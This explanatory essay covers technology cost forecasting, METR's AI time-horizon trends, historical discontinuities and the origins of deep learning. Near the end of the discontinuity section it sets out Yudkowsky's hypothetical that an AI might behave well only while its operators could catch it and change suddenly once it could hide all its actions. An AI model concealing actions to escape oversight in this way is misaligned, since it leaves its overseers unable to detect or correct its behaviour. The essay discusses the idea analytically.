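New energy technologies do not always get cheaper. Commercial nuclear power began at about the same time as solar, and Farmer and Lafond show that the cost of its electricity in the United States has generally risen since, by a factor of two or three. The price of coal has gone up and down for 150 years without any long-run trend. A forecaster therefore needs the price record of the particular technology being forecast.

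### How Moore's law outlived several kinds of transistor

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He had only a few years of data, but he extended the trend for another decade and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. The industry came close. Moore then lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law.

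The trend continued through several changes in technology. In the 1970s and 1980s manufacturers replaced the early bipolar transistors with types that were easier to shrink and used less power. Around 2005 they had trouble with smaller transistors, which leaked current and overheated if they ran faster. Engineers kept adding transistors by changing the insulating material, building transistors as thin upright fins and, from 2019, printing the patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

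After 2004, the speed of chips grew much more slowly than the number of transistors on them. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor that year, and twenty years later its fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz. If speed had doubled every two years, it would have reached almost 3,900 gigahertz, so a forecaster who extrapolated it in 2004 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 600. Extrapolating the number of transistors would have worked well, but a forecaster could not have known from the two curves before 2004 which one to trust.

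Moore's law was also partly a target. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each coming generation of chips would require, so that equipment makers could have their machines ready in time. This may have helped keep progress regular. But hard disks have improved just as steadily, and Farmer and Lafond point out that disk capacity depends on different physics.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a simple test of Moore's law by Zhang and colleagues. They fitted the trend to processors from 1970 to 2014 and used it to forecast the next four years. All the transistor counts fell within the forecast range, though four years is a short test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

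### Wright's law and Moore's law

There are two common formulas for a falling cost. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, published the older one in 1936. He found that each time the number of aeroplanes built doubled, the cost of making one fell by about the same percentage. If $x$ is cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, then

$$\text{cost} = a\,x^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the cost of the first unit. Doubling $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the cost falls by a fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$, which economists call the *learning rate*. For solar modules the learning rate has been about 20 percent, so $b$ is about 0.32. The relationship is called an *experience curve*, or Wright's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Ford's Model T followed it quite well.

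The other formula generalises Moore's law from transistors to any cost that falls exponentially over time:

$$\text{cost}_t = c_0\,e^{-kt}$$

The two formulas coincide when cumulative output also grows exponentially. If $x_t = x_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law gives

$$\text{cost}_t = a\,(x_0 e^{gt})^{-b} = (a\,x_0^{-b})\,e^{-bgt}$$

This is Moore's law with $k = bg$. If the learning rate is 20 percent and cumulative output doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years, or 10.6 percent a year. This is close to what happened with solar modules.

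Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when growth in output changes. If cumulative output grew by only 10 percent next year, Wright's law would predict a 3 percent fall in the cost of a solar module, while the time trend would still predict a fall of about 10 percent. The difference matters for policy because, if production itself lowers costs, German subsidies made panels cheaper for the whole world. But falling prices also increase sales, so a close fit between output and cost does not prove that output caused the fall in cost.

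Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these two formulas and four others in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using data on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early years of a record and checked it against the later years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close because output had usually grown exponentially. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the study as finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily with the length of the forecast, at about 2.5 percent a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster who has only dates and prices can therefore do almost as well as one who also has output data, at least while output keeps growing at its usual rate.

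### How far past trends could be trusted

To estimate how wrong such a forecast is likely to be, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past data on 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. For each starting year, they averaged only the five most recent yearly changes in cost, projected that average up to twenty years ahead, and compared the result with what happened.

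They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend. Every year it moves by the average amount plus a random surprise, and a surprise is permanent unless a later one happens to cancel it. If $K$ is the standard deviation of the surprises, $m$ is the number of past yearly changes and $\tau$ is the number of years ahead, the squared error is on average about

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

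The first term grows because surprises add up. The second reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the trend, since the effect of an error in the estimated slope grows with every further year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket equals $10 + 20 = 30$ with five past changes and $10 + 3 = 13$ with 33, so the longer record cuts the typical error by about a third. Even an infinite record would eliminate only the second term.

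The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to surprises that tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly all forecast horizons up to twenty years. They tried records of up to 16 yearly changes, and the longer ones gave better forecasts. The fastest-improving technologies tended to have the largest surprises.

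The test favors extrapolation more than it appears to. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. The results therefore apply best to technologies that have already been improving for a long time, and even then the trend may end.

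### Forecasting the price of solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules after 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, and the surprises had a standard deviation of 0.15. For 2030, which is 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17} \approx \$0.15 \text{ per watt}$$

The simple error formula gives a standard deviation of $0.15 \times \sqrt{17 + 17^2/33} \approx 0.76$. The correction for runs of good and bad years raises this to 1.03. A 95 percent interval covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side, so it extends from

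$$0.15 \times e^{-1.96 \times 1.03} \approx \$0.02 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.15 \times e^{1.96 \times 1.03} \approx \$1.13$$

The same calculation for other years gives the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2024 | 11 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.24 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

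The interval for 2030 is wide enough to leave a 5 percent chance of no fall in price, despite more than thirty years of rapid decline. It was not too wide, because by 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars, close to the bottom of the range for that year. Some of this fall came from a glut that forced manufacturers to sell at a loss, so it may not all last.

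Official forecasts of solar power did much worse. For years the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, showed annual installations levelling off while the real figure kept climbing. For *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for the years 2010 to 2020 from the large energy models used in climate policy. The average projection was for the cost to fall by 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year, which adds up to 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent under the average projection. Extending the old trend of 10 percent a year would also have been too cautious, but much less so. Way and colleagues used this extrapolation method for their own forecasts because researchers had already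 tested it on more than 50 technologies.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports a similar result from a 2021 study of six energy technologies, in which both experts and formulas tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. But Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

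### How METR measures AI time horizons

AI has no natural equivalent of dollars per watt. The closest thing to a standard trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with a success rate of 50 percent. The length refers to how long the task takes a person, and the model itself may finish much sooner. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure:

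1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. METR runs each model about eight times on every task.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point at which this curve passes through 50 percent.

A simple version of the curve, for a task that takes a person time $t$ and a model with horizon $h$, is

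$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

where $s$ sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. With $s = 1$, a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on tasks of 16 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only one hour. People who quote different horizons for the same model are often using different success rates.

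How long a task takes people turned out to be a good guide to how hard it is for AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely on tasks that took more than about four hours.

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50 percent horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and a trend fitted only to models since 2024 gave 89 days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later estimated doubling times of about four months.

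These differences may look small, but they compound quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Two years of growth from there would give:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.5 | 58 hours, or a week and a half of work |
| Four months | 6 | 320 hours, or two months of work |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 1,470 hours, or nine months of work |

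The highest forecast is 25 times the lowest. Farmer and Lafond's formula partly explains why it is risky to extrapolate from two years of data. When the forecast horizon $\tau$ is longer than the record $m$, error in the estimated slope adds more to the forecast error than all the future surprises. Longer records also gave better forecasts in their data, which is a reason to give the seven-month trend some weight. But their method assumes that the true slope stays the same, and several readings since 2024 have been well above the old trend. A doubling time of four months seems a reasonable central guess for software tasks, though the solar example suggests a wide interval around it.

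### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the tasks in the original collection took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve of its success rate falls to 50 percent at a task length beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can move that point a long way. For this reason, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. By the spring of 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had reached that limit.

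In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates of how long people would take, which adds another source of error.

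Even the human times for shorter tasks are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the people who did the hard tasks were more skilled than those who did the easy ones, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

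Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth while the best models were crossing the range from two to 30 minutes may reflect the choice to measure difficulty in human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so the problem should affect the more recent trend less.

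Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that nobody has a scale on which each additional unit represents the same improvement in AI. Without one, he argues, statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" have no clear meaning. Farmer and Lafond faced a milder version of this problem with televisions, whose quality improved so much that price alone understates their progress. Lewis's objection is strong against claims about AI in general, but weaker against a forecast of how a model will do on a particular set of tasks, which somebody can later check.

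### The Epoch Capabilities Index and real work

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so the index can compare models that were not all given the same tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index.

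These figures fit the time horizons surprisingly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. This only weakly confirms the four-month figure, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured and both methods rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

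Naam mainly argues that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. By his estimate, models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he derives from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert in that field might work up to ten times faster. The rest probably arises because ordinary work is messy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

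Naam also thinks that AI's performance on real work is improving much more slowly than its benchmark scores. OpenAI's data are less clear. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were therefore more successful in October on the longer tasks than they had been in March on tasks half as long. If researchers had kept giving them the same kinds of work, the length of task they could do at a 23 percent success rate would have more than doubled in seven months. That would rule out a standstill, but it is compatible with both METR's old trend and the faster ones. Naam looks at 80 percent success, where progress could well be slower because one unreliable step can make an otherwise capable system fail.

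### What a trend leaves out

Average scores also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. METR's earlier comparison across fields found horizons of about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, compared with an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Forecasters cannot use the rising trend in software tasks to predict when models will design useful tests, because developers can train a model far more easily where a computer can check the answer.

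The trend is also little help in predicting what customers will do. In 1958 a perfect forecast of solar prices would have shown when the cells would be cheap enough for roofs, but not that Japan and Germany would pay people to install them long before then. Those subsidies increased production and probably made prices fall sooner. Even if we knew how long a task AI could manage in 2028, we would still have to work out which firms would trust it with such tasks and what they would reorganise to use it.

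A long record also doesn't show when a trend's slope will change. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several such breaks, which are part of the reason their intervals are wide, but they did not try to predict when one would occur. Forecasters of AI may be facing a break now. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

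## Penicillin, the Atlantic telegraph, the atomic bomb and sudden advances

Chips and solar modules improved quickly but fairly steadily. Some other technologies had a *discontinuity*, an advance that exceeds the previous trend by many years' worth of progress. Extending the old trend would have been useless for predicting these advances. If AI is likely to have one, even a careful forecast of its time horizons could be far too low. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathered historical records to find out how common discontinuities are for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

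### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the earlier records had been rising, usually along a straight line or an exponential curve. They worked out how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. For a straight line,

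$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{old gain per year}} - \text{years since last record}$$

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, shows how this works. Until then messages went by ship, so the earlier trend is the one in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. The fastest liners crossed at 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 0.2113 knots a year. The cable could deliver a 140-character message in roughly four hours, as fast as a ship travelling at 455 knots. The jump was therefore

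$$\frac{455 - 14.15}{0.2113} - 2 \approx 2{,}085 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first telegraph cable 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend, but that figure depends heavily on the shape of the trend. The speed of liners had also been growing by 1.7 percent a year, and at that rate ships would have reached the cable's 455 knots in about 200 years. The choice of curve matters even more for the second cable, which opened in 1866 and was 78 times as fast as the first. AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 1,335 years, but it was only about 12 years ahead of an exponential curve that includes the first cable.

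### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them had jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. There were 88 such jumps, and 39 exceeded a hundred years of progress. Many came from sparse or noisy records, in which a departure from the trend is not very surprising, so AI Impacts called a jump *robust* only if it judged that the jump clearly broke an established trend.

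Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the two Atlantic cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

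At least one of these jumps appears in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. That is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, social media and readers offered a bounty, searched the internet for pictures of abrupt graphs, and then chose cases for which they could find data. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 8 percent. Both samples are small and depend on judgements about what counts as a discontinuity.

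The base rate for sudden advances also depends on whether it is measured per year or as a share of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or about 1 percent per decade, but supplied about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends. The yearly rate is low partly because some records cover thousands of years in which little happened. The 14 percent is therefore the better starting point for estimating the chance that a fast-moving technology like AI will reach some level of ability in a jump, though it too is probably an overestimate, given how AI Impacts chose the trends.

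### The cable that failed

Telegraphs were already working on land when Cyrus Field, an American businessman, set out to lay a telegraph cable under the Atlantic. After several failures, his company got one working in August 1858, and crowds celebrated in the streets of New York. Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took more than 16 hours to send. Grace points out that at that speed, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

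The cable kept breaking down and soon failed completely. It lasted six weeks according to AI Impacts, but three according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022). Korzekwa, who worked on the discontinuity study, attributes the failure to disagreements within Field's team about how signals travel along a very long cable.

Cornish engineers also lacked a theory, but they could learn from dozens of engines that ran day and night. Field's team had to cross an ocean for every full trial, so tinkering was slow and expensive. Raising money took most of the following eight years. In 1865 a new cable broke after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The next cable, laid in 1866, worked.

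The *Great Eastern*, which laid the successful cable, was another of the ten discontinuities. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand, and the ship lost money for years before its owners sold it for cable work. A forecaster could not have inferred demand for very large ships from its record size. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

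### Penicillin's lost decade

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed by chance that a mould on one of his culture plates was killing the bacteria around it. Researchers agreed that the mould made an antibacterial substance, penicillin, but disagreed about how well it dissolved, whether it was stable and whether it would work as a medicine. Fleming himself insisted it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body. Korzekwa largely blames such doubts for a ten-year delay in the drug's development. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain eventually pursued penicillin as an injection, but the first apparatus for purifying it produced too little to save the first patient.

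AI Impacts looked for a sudden fall in American syphilis cases and deaths, since treating syphilis was one of penicillin's main uses. It found no drop equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", that worked about as well in patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was that it was much easier on patients. The older drug was very unpleasant to take, though still an improvement on mercury or deliberate infection with malaria, which doctors had been using shortly before.

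Penicillin was less likely to cause a sudden jump in progress against syphilis because an effective treatment already existed. It may have caused a much larger jump for infections with no effective treatment, but AI Impacts did not measure those. Someone who tracked only syphilis deaths would have seen steady progress and missed penicillin's importance.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb's design and main use were both deliberate, so it is useful here mainly as a contrast with unplanned technologies. As with the laser, the science came first. Physicists mostly came to think such a weapon plausible in about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP on building it.

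Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Earlier explosives had improved only about fourfold in a thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates the jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming exponential growth. Assuming linear growth, it would be millions of years. The jump was so large because splitting an atomic nucleus releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction.

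The theory behind the atomic bomb left scientists on the project unsure how well the first one would work. Their estimates of the size of the explosion varied widely, and some expected the device to fail entirely.

The atomic bomb was not clearly a cheaper explosive than TNT. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Building one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 if the whole project's cost is divided among the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price covers only the explosive material while the bomb figures cover complete weapons. But the estimates show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar like the one in power per pound.

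### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa drew four patterns from these and other major advances. He did not check them systematically, and he estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally credible, that estimate would still imply about 84 percent confidence in each, since $0.84^4 \approx 0.5$.

The first pattern is that the earliest version of a technology nearly always has little practical value. The first plane to fly nonstop across the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland, the first laser made a spot too faint to photograph for publication, and Savery's steam pump was little use in deep mines. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors concentrating on whatever will get the device to work at all and neglecting everything else. The telegraph cable and penicillin both fit the pattern. The atomic bomb is his clearest exception. Its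 builders needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

His second pattern is that progress speeds up after a major advance. Between 1800 and 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, the intensity doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Nuclear weapons also improved about a thousandfold in their first 15 years. Korzekwa concedes that the steady trend of Moore's law is an obvious counterexample.

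The timing is less clear for the other two cases. The second cable was a huge improvement on the first, but for eight years between them there was no working cable. Penicillin made little progress for a decade after Fleming noticed it. It fits the pattern only if one starts counting when it was purified, and a forecaster in 1930 could not have known that this would take ten years. Grace's finding about the trends is more useful. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that someone who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue.

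Korzekwa also finds that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. For decades before the cable, steamships had been cutting the time it took to cross the Atlantic. The "magic bullet" preceded penicillin, and chemists made at least one notable improvement in explosives a few years before the bomb. He considers this pattern weaker than the second pattern. Nearly all technology was speeding up between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention of the period would have followed some rapid progress. The earlier advances also gave little warning of what was coming. A faster steamship does not lead to a telegraph cable, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 was still less than twice as powerful as TNT.

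The last pattern is that experts disagree about which methods will work until one of them does. All three cases fit. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to be viable. But people who disagreed about methods mostly agreed on what the problem was, and Korzekwa found no major disagreement among the teams competing to fly the Atlantic. The pattern is hard to use in a forecast because experts disagree just as much about many ideas that never work. Korzekwa's cases show that expert doubt is weak evidence against a technology, but because he looked mainly at successes, they can't show that such doubt makes success more likely.

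Korzekwa expects AI to differ from this typical case, but describes what would happen if it did not:

- Important new methods or abilities would first appear in systems that are generally poor, and much more valuable or dangerous ones would follow quickly.
- A very large effort, such as a multi-billion-dollar government project, might produce a first version that is already a major global risk.
- Progress just before the advance would more likely be accelerating than stagnant, though the earlier successes might not be direct ancestors of the new system.
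- Researchers would go on arguing about whether the ability is feasible, and which methods could produce it, until somebody demonstrated it.

The second possibility is based on one exception, the atomic bomb. Its builders had an unusual reason to skip a poor first version, because testing one would have used up scarce material. AI developers can usually test a weak system with few resources, so secrecy and a large budget alone might not produce the same result.

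### Would a smooth measure have given a warning?

If poor versions usually come first, people may have time to prepare for the good ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already changing the world. In economic terms, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that developers will be trying to make AI useful, and people who work hard on something tend to improve it in many small steps. Abrupt changes are more likely in features that nobody is trying to improve.

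Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, replied in 2021. He accepts that some earlier system will look, in hindsight, like a weaker version of the later one, but denies that its impact will have been proportionate. A system with 95 percent of the technology might have much less than 10 percent of the impact, so people can always find something that changed smoothly, even if they had no useful warning.

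One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. Grace stresses that this analogy has nothing to do with the power of the bomb. It concerns how abruptly a single pile goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive. Suppose that each atom that splits causes $k$ others to split, on average. If $k$ is below 1, one initial split leads to a total of

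$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

If each split atom causes $k$ more splits on average, a single split leads to a total of 10 when $k = 0.9$ and 100 when $k = 0.99$. When $k = 1.01$, the total grows without limit, and the thousandth round alone has about 21,000 splits. The builders increase $k$ only a little with each layer they add to the pile, but once $k$ passes 1, the reaction grows instead of dying out. Anyone who knew the formula and kept measuring the pile could have predicted when this would happen, while someone who recorded only its heat output would have seen almost nothing beforehand.

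The bomb gives each side some support, though Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument in this case. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for ways to improve them, and cites the bomb as some evidence. Armies had long wanted cheaper explosives, and the bomb did not clearly bring a sudden drop in cost. But a military planner who followed only the cost per ton would have missed that one aircraft could now carry the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT. No army had used a weaker nuclear weapon first, and the project was secret.

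The cable and penicillin fit Christiano's view better, because in each case a weak version came at least eight years before the useful one. Anyone who read about the Queen's message in 1858 had good reason to expect fast communication across the Atlantic eventually. Yet Yudkowsky is right that the early version had little effect relative to its technology. The 1858 cable did carry telegraph messages across the Atlantic, but it had almost no lasting use.

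Grace's comparison of different kinds of measures also supports Christiano's view. Trends in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because about half of the jumps in the first group come from overlapping records for tall structures and large warships.

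Ship size also shows how a smooth curve can mislead. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that AI Impacts found. The hyperbola made the past look orderly, but it would have forecast ships approaching infinite size in the late 1860s.

A smooth trend is more useful when the forecaster also knows what threshold it has to cross. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Aircraft then improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. Once they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, they broke it by a factor of four. Intercontinental missiles were even more predictable. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic by the shortest route it has to start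 coasting at about 7,000 knots. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds rise could have forecast the jump of 1957.

Yudkowsky thinks AI may have thresholds of this kind. An AI that could hide only some of its actions would have a reason to behave well, because its operators might catch it misbehaving. It would lose that reason once it could hide everything, so its behaviour might change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved gradually. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to cross this threshold, whereas the designers of aircraft and missiles knew how wide the Atlantic was.

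## Deep learning as a technology that advanced by unexpected routes

Researchers built today's AI largely from parts that other people had made for other purposes, and they rarely knew what their next system would be able to do. Their method is *deep learning*, in which a program called a neural network learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, also called parameters, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. During training, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's errors, and the computer changes every weight slightly to reduce them. After many repetitions, the network may recognise a cat even though nobody has programmed in a description of one.

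### Game chips and AlexNet

Most of the ideas behind deep learning were old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and notes that researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 Yann LeCun used it to train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. But large networks took far too long to train on ordinary processors (CPUs), which carry out complicated instructions more or less one after another and fetch data from memory through a single channel. Neural networks need matrix multiplication, which consists of a huge number of simple multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another.

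The graphics processing unit, or GPU, has many small processors that work at the same time. Chip makers designed it to draw scenes in video games, which requires repeating the same simple calculation for a great many points. In the 2000s a few researchers tried running neural networks on GPUs. Nvidia made this easier in 2007 by releasing software for running other kinds of calculation on its graphics chips. Nvidia wanted customers in science and engineering, so the new use was not a complete accident, but hardly anybody was then buying chips for neural networks.

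Researchers also needed data. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, began work in 2006 on ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million photographs labelled by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. It had 60 million parameters, according to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and Krizhevsky trained it on two gaming GPUs. Each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3 percent of photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

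By AI Impacts' method, this was a small jump. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year, so AlexNet was ahead of the trend by

$$\frac{25.8 - 15.3}{2.4} - 1 \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in AlexNet's error rate, though two earlier contests are too few to establish a trend with much confidence. Someone who followed only the error rate would have seen a good year of progress but missed the change of method. AlexNet mattered mainly because researchers could keep improving it by adding layers and GPUs, and within a few years nearly every serious entrant was using a neural network.

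### The transformer

Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one word at a time. The computer had to finish each word before starting the next, so much of a GPU sat idle. In 2014 researchers added attention, which let the network look back at whichever words of the original sentence mattered most for the next word of the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped recurrence.

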